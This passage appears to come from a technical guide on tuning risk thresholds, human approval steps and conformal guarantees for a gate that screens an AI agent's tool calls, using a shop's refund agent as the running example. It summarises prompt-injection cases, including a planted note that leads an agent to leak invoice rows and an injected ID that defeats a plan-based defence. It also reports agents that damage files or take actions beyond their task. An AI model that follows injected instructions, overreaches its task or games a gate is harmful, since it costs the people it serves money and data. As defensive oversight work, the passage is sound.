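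Below a catch rate of about 0.062, the approval band vanishes and only one threshold remains, at *B*/(*M* + *B*), or 0.048. At that score ALLOW and BLOCK cost the same, so it is where a second opinion is worth most. The band exists only if

$$(d-f)\,\frac{MB}{M+B} > c$$

For the shop, the fraction is £47.62. The difference *d* − *f* measures how well the reviewer tells harmful refunds from harmless ones. A reviewer who rejects 10% of both kinds, or who approves everything, adds nothing, however cheap the review.

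### When harm is rare

Suppose 50 refunds in 10,000 are harmful, and the gate flags 90% of them and 5% of the rest. It flags 45 harmful refunds and about 498 harmless ones, so about 8% of its flags are correct.

Better detection barely changes that percentage. If the gate caught all 50 harmful refunds, about 9% of the flags would be correct. Cutting the false-flag rate from 5% to 1% instead would raise the figure to 31%.

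In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) made this calculation for software that watches computer logs for break-ins. He assumed a million log records a day, two intrusions of ten records each, and one security officer who also had other work. Even if the software caught every intrusion, it could flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless records for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it flagged 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real.

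A low share of correct flags doesn't by itself mean that the gate flags too much. The cost depends on what the shop does with the flagged refunds:

| Treatment of the 543 flagged refunds | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Let them all run | £45,000 |
| Block them all | £24,900 |
| Review them all, reviewer catches 90% | £6,100 |
| Review them all, reviewer catches 13.6% | £40,500 |

Eleven of every twelve flagged refunds (92%) are harmless, but checking them all at £2 each is well worth the money if the reviewer is good. If the reviewer is poor, the shop would do better to block every flagged refund.

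A reviewer who sees mostly false alarms may become less careful. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants. He concluded that most operators would have lost faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings were false. The shop's reviewers can't ignore a held refund, because a customer is waiting for it, but they can approve it without looking. The catch rate may therefore fall as the band widens, although the formula treats it as fixed.

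*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is costly when real attackers are rare, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

### A reviewer who can check forty refunds a day

The shop may have a fixed number of reviewers, whatever the formula recommends. Suppose it scores 1,000 refunds a day and about five are harmful. Of these refunds, 798 score below 0.003 and two score 0.315 or more. The other 200 fall in the approval band:

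| Score | Refunds a day | Expected harmful | Cost if they run | Cost if reviewed | Saving per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 to 0.01 | 120 | 0.6 | £600 | £419 | £1.51 |
| 0.01 to 0.02 | 40 | 0.6 | £600 | £179 | £10.52 |
| 0.02 to 0.315 | 40 | 2.0 | £2,000 | £318 | £42.05 |

The cost-based threshold of 0.003 requires 200 reviews a day. If the only reviewer has time for 40, the shop can list recent scores below the upper threshold from highest to lowest and set the lower threshold at the score where reviews would average 40 a day. In this example, the lower threshold becomes 0.02, about six times the cost-based one. Leaving the other 160 refunds a day unchecked costs the shop about £600 more than reviewing them would, even after paying for the reviews.

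The comparison also shows what extra staff time is worth. At a score of 0.02, one more review saves about £15 after its £2 cost, but near 0.003 it saves almost nothing. The first reviews therefore prevent the most harm per review. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes the same diminishing return in Chow's original setting, where the rejection threshold equals the slope of the trade-off between errors and declined cases.

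It is slightly better to raise *c* in both formulas until the expected number of reviews fits the capacity of 40 than to move only the lower threshold. A refund scored 0.30 is so close to the upper threshold that reviewing it saves only £2.30 compared with blocking it, and reviewing one scored 0.015 would save more. With *c* at £17, the review band runs from 0.020 to 0.215.

An organization that can't estimate what its mistakes cost may prefer to start from a review limit anyway. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) does this by limiting the rejection rate separately for each class. But a manager should know that a capacity limit still implies a price. At a threshold of 0.02, the shop accepts an average loss of up to £20 on a refund to avoid reviewing it.

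The threshold shouldn't rise automatically on busy days. An attacker could fill the queue with dozens of medium-risk refund requests, and the gate would then release others it would normally hold. Letting the queue grow is safer, although customers will wait longer.

### Two pairs of thresholds in STARS

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the thresholds matter when the ranking stays the same. They searched 2,940 combinations of score weights and thresholds on validation data and chose two. One choice put ranking and calibration first, and held calls from 0.60 and blocked them from 0.75. The other put the quality of the verdicts first, and used 0.30 and 0.35. Both had the same ranking quality on each test set:

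| Measure | Familiar attacks, high thresholds | Familiar attacks, low thresholds | Held-out attacks, high thresholds | Held-out attacks, low thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious recall | 2.5% | 23.8% | 15.7% | 51.9% |
| False blocks | 0% | 15.3% | 0% | 33.8% |
| Task completion | 91.9% | 72.6% | 88.9% | 51.3% |

Malicious recall is the share of dangerous calls that the gate catches. The high thresholds rarely interfere with harmless work but miss nearly all the familiar attacks. On the held-out prompt injections, the low thresholds catch about half the dangerous calls and leave nearly half the harmless tasks unfinished.

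The two choices use different weights for the static and context scores as well as different thresholds. Their ranking measures still agree to four decimal places, which is odd because changing the weights would normally reorder at least a few calls.

The better choice depends on how common harm is, so thresholds that work well on a benchmark may not suit the shop. For familiar attacks, the percentages mean that the low thresholds caught 43 more dangerous calls and blocked 38 more harmless ones. That looks worthwhile in a test where 45% of calls should have been held or blocked, if a miss costs twenty times as much as a false block. At the shop, only 0.5% of refunds should be held or blocked. If the same percentages held there, the low thresholds would catch about 11 more harmful refunds in 10,000, saving £10,600, and block about 1,525 more harmless ones, costing £76,000. Leaving aside the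 cost of reviews, the low thresholds would save money only if more than about 3.5% of refunds were harmful.

Thresholds don't always matter this much. *NEXUS* (2026) compared its default thresholds, 0.75 and 0.70, with the pair that did best on validation data, 0.30 and 0.10. Both pairs had the same F1, a measure that combines misses and false alarms. Intervention accuracy was 66.7% with the defaults and 65.1% with the other pair, a difference of about one test case. The thresholds have less effect in *NEXUS* because its score only helps decide whether to escalate and isn't the main detector.

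### Guessed costs

Nobody at the shop knows that a false block costs £50. Liu and colleagues call the estimation of losses a main difficulty in applying three-way decisions. The usual reply is a sensitivity analysis, which changes one estimate at a time and recomputes the thresholds:

| Change | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.003 | 0.315 |
| Miss costs £500 | 0.007 | 0.475 |
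| Miss costs £2,000 | 0.002 | 0.189 |
| False block costs £25 | 0.003 | 0.181 |
| False block costs £100 | 0.004 | 0.485 |
| Review costs £4 | 0.006 | 0.302 |
| Reviewer rejects 10% of harmless refunds | 0.008 | 0.297 |
| Reviewer catches 80% of harmful refunds | 0.004 | 0.189 |

The refund scored 0.08 goes to a reviewer in every row, so the shop doesn't need to agree on the costs to decide how to handle it. A refund scored 0.25 goes to a reviewer in five of the eight rows, and the gate blocks it in the other three.

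The shop can test last month's refunds at both ends of each range and ask a manager to review only those whose verdict changes.

Some wrong estimates cost far more than others. If a miss really costs £500 but the shop uses the old lower threshold, it reviews a refund scored 0.005 that it should have let run, and loses about 75p. But if the reviewer really catches 13.6% of harmful refunds instead of 90%, sending a refund scored 0.2 for approval costs £175.60 on average, compared with £40 for blocking it. The shop should therefore measure its reviewers' catch rate before it refines the other estimates.

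### Refunds on either side of a threshold

A refund scored 0.314 goes to a person for review and one scored 0.316 is blocked, although no score is precise enough to distinguish them. This hardly matters to the shop, because the two verdicts cost the same at the threshold and nearly the same close to it. At 0.314, review costs £34.09 and BLOCK costs £34.30.

The difference is bigger for the customers, since one gets a review and the other is refused. The average cost doesn't show this, because *B* averages the harm of a refusal over everyone the gate wrongly blocks. A shop that cares about the difference can let blocked customers ask for a review, which adds to the reviewers' work only when a customer objects.

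### Scores that are wrong near a threshold

Chow assumed that the program has the true probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues, who found that his rule performs poorly when the estimates are badly wrong. In the earlier table of 1,000 scored refunds, only 25% of the 80 with an average score of 0.45 were harmful. A gate that uses those scores without correcting them blocks nearly all 80. At a true probability of 0.25, reviewing each one would have cost £9.75 less than blocking it.

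But the score only has to be accurate enough to put each refund on the right side of each threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* explains that if the threshold is 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Recalibration can help. In *NEXUS*, Platt scaling cut the expected calibration error to less than a sixth of its original value on a synthetic benchmark of 428 cases.

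The lower threshold is harder to check. If 1,000 refunds score close to 0.003 and three turn out harmful, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06% to 0.9%. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) proves a limit on the loss from using estimated probabilities. The limit shrinks with the square root of the number of labelled examples in the rarer class, here the harmful ones, so halving it takes four times as many. The theorem also requires a minimum number of harmful examples, which is about 5,300 for 95% confidence and ten score bands that each hold at least 5% of each class. At five a day, the shop would need almost three years to collect them.

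Another method needs no probabilities, only a score that ranks refunds well by risk. The shop can try many pairs of thresholds on past refunds with known outcomes, add up the costs of each pair and keep the cheapest. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* reports that a rule of this kind, which picks two points on the curve of detections against false alarms, is equivalent to Chow's rule in theory and has done better on real data.

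Thresholds chosen this way can fail on new data. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) set a threshold for a text-similarity guardrail so that at most 3 of 192 legitimate replies raised an alarm, a rate below 2%. On 192 new legitimate replies, the guardrail raised 15 false alarms with one model and 69 with another.

### Statistical guarantees

Conformal risk control uses labelled examples to choose a threshold that limits how often harmful actions run. It requires no cost estimates and works even if the score is badly calibrated. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents that operate a phone. A trained model scores the risk of each proposed tap or keystroke. If the score is at or below the threshold, the action runs. Otherwise, a second model recommends asking the user, reconsidering or aborting.

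To set the threshold, the operator takes *n* labelled actions and counts how many harmful ones would run at each candidate threshold τ. If that count is *k*(τ) and the budget for harm is α, the method picks the highest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{k(\tau)+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the next action being harmful and getting through. With 4,999 labelled refunds and a budget of 0.001, *k* can be at most 4, so the shop raises the threshold as far as it can without letting a fifth harmful refund run. On average over possible samples, the chance that the next refund is harmful and runs without review is then at most 1 in 1,000. The formula sets only the lower threshold, so the shop still has to set the upper one using costs or some other basis.

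The budget limits the harmful actions that run as a share of all proposed actions, including those the gate holds. With a budget of 0.01, if only half the proposed actions run, up to 2% of those could be harmful. Feng and colleagues describe this budget as allowing at most 1% of autonomous actions to be harmful, which the formula doesn't guarantee. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) limits the risk among released outputs alone, with a chosen level of confidence, but this takes much more data. With its standard bound, certifying a harm rate of 0.5% at 95% confidence would take about 74,000 released outputs, even if none were harmful.

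A guarantee on the overall rate of harm can also be meaningless when harm is rare. If 0.5% of the shop's refunds are harmful, letting every refund run already keeps the overall rate at 0.5%. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) separates the overall rate from the rate among attacked cases, and shows how to guarantee the second by calibrating on attacked cases only. To guarantee that it lets through at most 10% of harmful refunds, the shop would need at least nine labelled harmful refunds, all scoring above the threshold.

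They worry mainly that a single budget can hide failures in a small but dangerous category, so they score each value in a tool call separately and give each role, such as a recipient or a credential, its own threshold. In their data, about 12% of the values were targets, such as a payee. A budget of 1% over all values could therefore allow violations in about 8% of targets. On one benchmark, a controller with a single 10% budget had an overall violation rate of 2.9% but let through every attacked target. A shop with one budget for refunds, emails and deletions runs the same risk.

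Setting a separate budget for each role requires enough examples of that role. Rahman and colleagues had at most 22 credentials in any calibration set, far too few for a 1% budget, so they pooled credentials with other high-risk roles. The guarantee therefore applies to the pool as a whole, not to credentials specifically.

The stricter control also prevented a lot of useful work. Agents completed 9.9% of tasks when the gate rejected flagged calls, compared with 27.2% under a simpler fixed threshold and 35.1% with no defence. Replacing a flagged value with a trusted one raised the completion rate from 9.9% to 25.2%. Rahman and colleagues calculated these figures from recorded runs, so the agents could not try another approach after a refusal.

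A guard can meet its budget without reducing harm. On 150 harmful phone tasks, CORA had a harm rate of 4.37%, compared with 3.58% for AutoGLM, an agent tested without a guard. But CORA responded correctly on 79.8% of the tasks, compared with 44.4% for AutoGLM. On a matched set of benign tasks, CORA intervened wrongly in only 0.42% of cases.

Someone who tries many thresholds on the same data may also find one that looks safe only by luck. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) addresses this by testing every candidate rule on pilot data, with a correction for the number of candidates, and then picking the approved rule that automates the most work. The guarantee holds even though both steps use the same pilot data, and even if the score doesn't measure quality reliably.

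Conformal methods assume exchangeability, meaning that new cases resemble the labelled ones closely enough that shuffling the two together would make no difference. *Learn then Bet* (2026) assumes this separately within each class, such as runs that need intervention and runs that don't. An attacker who changes tactics breaks the assumption. Rahman and colleagues tested this by removing the attacker's exact wording from the text their detector compares. With a fixed threshold set on ordinary attacks, an average of 4.8% of all target values were both violated and allowed, rising to 60% in the worst case, against a budget of 2%. Recalibrating on the new attacks reduced the rate to 0.04%, but the detector had become nearly useless, and the gate blocked or changed 84% of the harmless values.

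## Running the approval step

How the shop runs the approval affects how well a reviewer can tell harmful calls from harmless ones, which in turn affects the width of the approval band.

### From hold to release

The sample log entry recorded a £40 refund on order 5518, which the gate held at a score of 0.08. From there, the shop could proceed like this:

1. The enforcement point stores the call without running it, and the agent receives a message that the refund is pending.
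2. The gate computes a *hash* of the tool name and all the arguments, a short code that changes if any of them changes.
3. A reviewer sees the exact refund and the reason the gate held it.
4. If the reviewer approves, the gate records an approval for that hash, valid for one use within ten minutes.
5. The gate evaluates the refund again, with the approval as an extra attribute, and releases it only if no rule now forbids it.
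6. If nobody has answered after four hours, the gate returns BLOCK and the agent tells the customer how to reach a member of staff.

The second evaluation is easy to leave out. Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, makes it part of a formal definition. Faramesh is an authorisation layer for agents, and its third verdict is DEFER:

$$\text{Eval}(A, P, S) \in \{\text{PERMIT},\ \text{DEFER},\ \text{DENY}\}$$

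*A* is the action in a standard form, *P* is the policy, and *S* is the current state of the system, including any approvals. The same three inputs always give the same verdict. After DEFER, the action stays suspended until a person answers, a time limit passes, or the policy or state changes. An approval changes *S*, and the system then evaluates the action again rather than running it directly.

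Suppose a colleague refunds order 5518 by phone while the agent's refund is waiting for approval. If the reviewer's approval released the money directly, the customer would receive £40 twice. Evaluating the refund again after approval prevents this, because a rule against refunding an order twice now blocks the payment.

The hash prevents the agent from submitting £400 after the reviewer approves £40. Faramesh puts each call into a standard form before hashing it, so reordering the fields doesn't change the hash but changing the amount does. The tool runs only if it receives a permit with the matching hash. A permit can have a validity period and a one-use limit, and an operator can revoke it before use. In Fatmi's tests, none of 10,000 attempts to reuse an old permit for a different action succeeded, and a million duplicate requests for one action never caused it to run twice. Fatmi works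 for the company that develops Faramesh and ran the tests on one computer. The tests cover only the software, since they involved no human reviewers.

One-use permits can block legitimate repeat actions. Two goodwill payments of £10 on the same order have the same hash, so the second won't run unless the policy allows repeats or the request includes a distinguishing detail, such as a ticket number.

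Faramesh also returns DENY if a time limit passes without a decision. For a single refund, this can cost more than letting the call run. With the shop's costs, refusing a refund scored 0.01 costs £49.50 on average, while letting it run costs £10. But if expired calls ran, an attacker could fill the queue and wait. The shop should refuse expired calls and keep the cost down by setting a deadline its staff can usually meet.

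### What the reviewer sees

A prompt that shows only the next action can hide what makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send an auditor "summary totals only". A planted note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send the auditor that file. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine.

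The group tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on harmful requests:

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original instruction and a log of earlier events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
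| The same facts, arranged around the combined effect of the action | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts, and it is uncertain whether rearranging those facts helped. After adjustment, the last screen had 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful approvals than the log, but the 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either screen. At the shop's costs, reviewers as accurate as those with the last screen would justify a band from 0.012 to 0.144, compared with 0.014 to 0.074 for those who saw only a description.

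Uninformative prompts also cause problems in real use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 of those 105, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. In 80 reports, the user had set the program to approve everything.

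*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should also show whether the action is recoverable. For the held refund, the reviewer's screen might look like this:

```
Action          refund £40 to original card, order 5518
Why held        score 0.08; account 3 days old, card changed today
Customer wrote  "Two of the cups were cracked when I opened the box."
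Courier record  delivered, no damage noted
If approved     money leaves today; the shop can rarely recover it
Deadline        16:20, then refused
```

The gate should fill in the amount and the card from the stored call, because the agent's own summary may be wrong or manipulated. Any statement about the combined effect of several steps should link to the records that support it. Hossain and colleagues warn that reviewers may trust a confident but wrong summary, though their study didn't test whether they do.

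### One dangerous command among dozens

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a much larger experiment. Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a model that checks each tool call and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic tested whether the classifier is at least as safe as people who read the prompts.

The company hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran in either case. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier. It published the totals and the two kinds of disagreement, and the other cells follow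 by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Blocking every command that either of them flagged would have caught 943 dangerous commands, only six more than the classifier alone. If testers could overrule the classifier, they would have reversed 800 of its 937 correct blocks.

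The share of dangerous commands that people rejected also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

People probably protect their own work more carefully than the 13.6% suggests, because the testers used an environment built for the study, where a destructive command threatened none of their own projects. Anthropic also sells the product that performed better. It doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier stopped in this experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Nor does it report how many testers were behind each figure in the fall from 17% to 5%, and those who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the rest in other ways.

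Reviewers did better in two independent studies. Hossain's volunteers rejected 45% of harmful requests even with the most basic screen. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) gave 113 people without software backgrounds a simulated day in which an agent proposed 18 actions. Seven went beyond the task, such as adding travel insurance or reading private messages. The 34 participants who decided on every action blocked those seven 59.6% of the time.

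But bad requests made up half of the prompts in one of these studies and seven of 18 in the other, while Anthropic's testers met only one in a whole session. The studies also differ in their participants, their tasks and what they count as bad, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the rarity of bad requests. The shop is closer to Anthropic's setting, because only about three of the 200 refunds a day in its cost-based approval band are harmful. The shop would be unwise to assume a catch rate of 60% until it has measured its own reviewers.

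Asking reviewers is not a reliable way to check whether they are paying attention. Based on a study of 12 people, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports that users can describe having paid less attention to an agent but may not recognise it while it is happening.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic sees this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, though it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

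The approval rate alone can't distinguish a careful reviewer from a careless one. In 50 days, the shop's band produces 10,000 held refunds, of which about 160 are harmful. Two reviewers might handle them like this:

| Reviewer | Harmful refunds rejected, of 160 | Harmless refunds rejected, of 9,840 | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 144 | 197 | 96.6% |
| Careless | 22 | 319 | 96.6% |

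A perfect reviewer would approve even more, at 98.4%. The approval rate does limit what review can achieve, because a reviewer who rejects 3% of calls can have stopped at most that many harmful ones. To tell the two reviewers apart, the shop has to know which refunds turned out harmful, or plant a known bad one, as Anthropic did.

Anthropic contrasts the 97% with users' responses to whole plans from Claude, which they reject 39% of the time. This shows that the same users do say no when they see a reason to. It is weaker evidence that they read plans more carefully, since they may reject a plan just because they want the work done differently, while a command to list files gives them little to disagree with.

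*Let the Agent Do It?* argues that a program shouldn't take repeated approvals of the same thing as proof that the user now trusts the agent, because the user may be approving out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

### When "always allow" writes a rule

Many tools let users skip repeated approval prompts, and users often do. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had manually created an allow-rule for shell commands. It also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. It isn't clear whether those two figures are shares of all users or of users with a rule. At some point, 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

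*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a click becomes policy in a system called SEAgent. SEAgent records how information flows between users, agents and tools, and compares each flow with its policies. If the matching policy returns "ask", the user sees the flow, a short explanation of the risk and three options. "Disallow" is the default. "Allow once" lasts until the agent finishes the current request. "Always allow this pattern" adds a policy that allows exactly this flow and takes priority from then on.

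This exception is far narrower than "allow Python". But SEAgent checks policies from most to least specific and acts on the first match, so a user's exception can override broader prohibitions, as an allow rule does in Radar. If the exception specifies the tools in the flow but not the amount, approving a £40 refund also approves a £480 one.

At the shop, "always allow" should therefore only propose a rule. A manager could turn the proposal into "allow refunds up to £60 for parcels the courier has confirmed lost, until 31 December", and the hard rules would still override it under the strictest-wins design.

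Asking people to write rules in advance may not reduce the reviewing much either. Yan had 35 of the participants choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. The rules cut the prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but this group blocked only 97 of 245 actions that went beyond the task (39.6%). After adjustment, its blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group that decided on every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 such actions that ran, so few of these failures came from careless "allow" rules.

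Getting fewer prompts didn't make the rule-writing group more careful. They approved 66.8% of the actions beyond the task that came up for approval, compared with 40.3% in the other group. Part of that difference is selection, because anyone who had chosen "never" got no prompt to reject. The comparison also calls for caution because Yan assigned some later recruits only to the rule-writing group, and because some of the extra actions were harmless. For example, all 31 participants in that group who saw the agent's request to call the airport and confirm a flight approved it.

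### Whether the agent can judge when to ask

An agent could also decide for itself when to stop and ask. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Three computer science students labelled the scenarios independently.

The models matched the students' majority answer in 50.6% to 73.4% of cases. Each student matched the other two in only 73.8% to 79.8% of cases. Depending on the model, the models acted in 20.2% to 58.8% of the cases where the students would have stopped, and stopped in 19.4% to 29.0% of the cases where the students would have acted.

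Agreeing often with the students doesn't show that a model has good judgement, either. Pochampally wrote a rule that looks only for certain risky words and phrases, and it agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models did. But the rule changed its answer in only 9 of 48 pairs of scenarios that differ in one important respect, such as whether a deleted file goes to the bin or is permanently erased.

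Every model asked less often when carrying out tasks with simulated tools than when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked for permission in 47.5% of its judgements but asked the user a question in 4.2% of its attempts at the same tasks. The test with tools hid the proposed action and didn't mention permission, so the cause of the drop is unclear, but a model's answers about when it would ask still poorly predict its behaviour.

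Written rules on when to ask helped a great deal. With them, three of the models got 97.3% to 100% right, averaged across the cases where they should act and the cases where they should ask. This is a reason to put the shop's approval rules in the agent's prompt as well as in the gate. The agent will then raise more questions early, and the gate will still hold the calls that the agent should have asked about but didn't.

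Whether the model acts after approval also depends on how it asked. Pochampally answered the models' questions with a fixed "Yes, go ahead with that action." After a simple request for permission, the model made the call in 117 of 120 cases. After a question about timing, it did so in only a third of cases, because "yes" doesn't answer "now or tomorrow?". The screen needs to let the reviewer answer such questions or correct an amount, and a corrected refund is a new call with a new hash.

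### Alternatives to a human reviewer

The results of Anthropic's experiment support using a second automated reviewer, as do those of Yan's study. In the study's third group, a model decided which of the 18 actions needed approval. It referred all seven that went beyond the task to the participants, along with three that the task required. The participants approved 46.1% of the requests for those seven. If the program had blocked all ten actions instead, none of the seven would have run, but the three required actions would have failed too. Eighteen actions are too few to show much about how often such a model errs.

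Some evidence also comes from real use. Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves at that time, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

An automated reviewer needs a fallback for actions it can't decide on. In Claude Code, a blocked agent usually finds a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the program returns to manual approval. For the shop's agent, pausing the session would be safer, because otherwise a tired person would be reviewing a hijacked agent's requests after three blocked attempts. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

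A safer version of the action sometimes removes the need for a decision. The shop could archive a duplicate order for 30 days instead of deleting it, or save a doubtful email as a draft. The gate has to check the new call like any other, and the agent has to know about the change so that it doesn't report the original action as done. Reducing a suspicious refund doesn't solve the problem, because the shop still loses money if the request is fraudulent. The safer action may also not do everything that was requested. In an audit of tool calls from DelegationBench, two reviewers judged all six narrower or safer actions to be safer than what the scenario proposed, but not equivalent to it.

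Asking the user for approval works well for a personal assistant, because the user owns the money and the files. The shop's agent talks to customers, so the user may be attempting fraud. The agent can ask a customer which of two orders she means, but her "yes" can't authorise a refund.

Approving a whole plan replaces many small decisions with one that people seem more willing to contest. It also fits how some people already work. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers who use coding agents set limits beforehand and plan with the agent, as well as watching it work and reviewing the result.

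The weakness is that a plan may leave out the values that matter. Ji and colleagues demonstrated this on CaMeL, a defence that fixes the order of tool calls from the user's request alone. A homeowner asked the agent to give his daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. The plan to read the message and then grant access was correct, but an attacker had added a different ID to the message. The agent followed the plan and gave the attacker access.

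A plan for the shop should therefore list the order, the amount and the recipient wherever the agent already has them. The gate can then compare each call with the approved plan and hold any call whose values the reviewer hasn't seen.

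## Handling risk that builds up over a session

Comparing each call with an approved plan controls what the call contains, but it doesn't limit how much harm many acceptable calls can do together. Suppose the support agent works through a night's email and issues 200 refunds, each with a score of 0.002. Every score is below the shop's lower threshold of 0.003, so all 200 refunds run without a reviewer. If the scores are right and the refunds are independent, the chance that at least one is harmful is

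$$1-(1-0.002)^{200} \approx 0.33$$

Letting all 200 calls run costs the shop £400 on average, while reviewing them all costs about £640. A shop that trusts its scores and cares only about average cost should therefore still follow the threshold and let them run. A limit on the whole session needs another justification, and the best one is that calls in the same session are rarely independent.

### How dependence changes the 33%

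The average number of harmful refunds per night is 200 × 0.002, or 0.4, whether or not they are independent. Dependence changes how the harm is spread across nights:

| Pattern of harm | Nights with any harmful refund | Average harmful refunds on those nights |
|---|---|---|
| Never two on the same night | 40% | 1 |
| Independent refunds | 33% | 1.2 |
| One night in 100 goes wrong, and a fifth of its refunds are harmful | 1% | 40 |
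| One night in 500 goes wrong, and all its refunds are harmful | 0.2% | 200 |

Attacks and software faults tend to look like the last two rows, because one planted instruction or one broken currency conversion affects many calls. In these cases, the calculation that assumes independence overstates how often a night goes wrong and badly understates the loss when it does. If each miss costs £1,000, the bad night in the third row costs £40,000.

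Dependence also gives the gate something to learn from. If refunds were independent, the earlier ones would tell it nothing about the next. On the bad night in the third row, the next refund has a 20% chance of being harmful, 100 times its score, and earlier calls may reveal this. To use that information, the gate has to keep some state:

| Approach | What the gate stores |
|---|---|
| Running budget | The task's limits and a total for each limited quantity |
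| History inside the score | Times of recent calls and refusals, and the end of any cooldown |
| Policy over the whole path | A summary of the task so far and a record shared by all agents |

### A running budget for each task

The 2007 IBM design counted excess risk against a reader's personal budget. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents. For each task, the system counts the tool calls, the calls that change data or contact a third party, and the tokens (units of text) the model uses. It compares each total with a separate limit rather than adding up risk scores.

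RATION bases its limits partly on past runs. A language model sorts earlier requests into categories, one of which covers cancellations, returns and refunds. For each category, RATION permits only the tools that appeared in harmless runs and sets each limit at the 95th percentile of those runs. If there are fewer than 20 runs, it uses the highest value observed. A request that fits no category gets every tool and the loosest limits.

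Other limits come from the user's request. Before the task starts, a model reads the request and extracts the values the user permits (such as an email recipient), the maximum amount per call, and the maximum total across calls (such as three emails). If the model's output is still malformed after one retry, the task goes ahead without these explicit limits, though the shop would do better to hold it.

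During the task, ordinary code checks every call. It blocks any call that breaks an explicit limit or uses an unlisted tool. If a call exceeds a limit based on past runs, the code holds it and sends the agent a message to reread the request and reconsider. That limit then rises by half so the agent can continue, for example from 20 calls to 30 and then 45. Du and colleagues suggest asking the user instead when one is present.

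They tested RATION on four sets of simulated tasks with planted instructions, always building the policy from requests outside the group being tested. Each cell gives the result without a defence and then with RATION:

| Test set | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| DTap, customer service only | 40.6% → 4.0% | 100% → 100% | 94.4% → 92.5% |
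| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 76.9% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

None of the 13 other defences in the comparison had both fewer successful attacks and more completed tasks under attack. But the AgentDyn and AgentDojo results come from an older model, GPT-4.1, because almost no attacks on those two sets succeeded against GPT-5.4, even without a defence.

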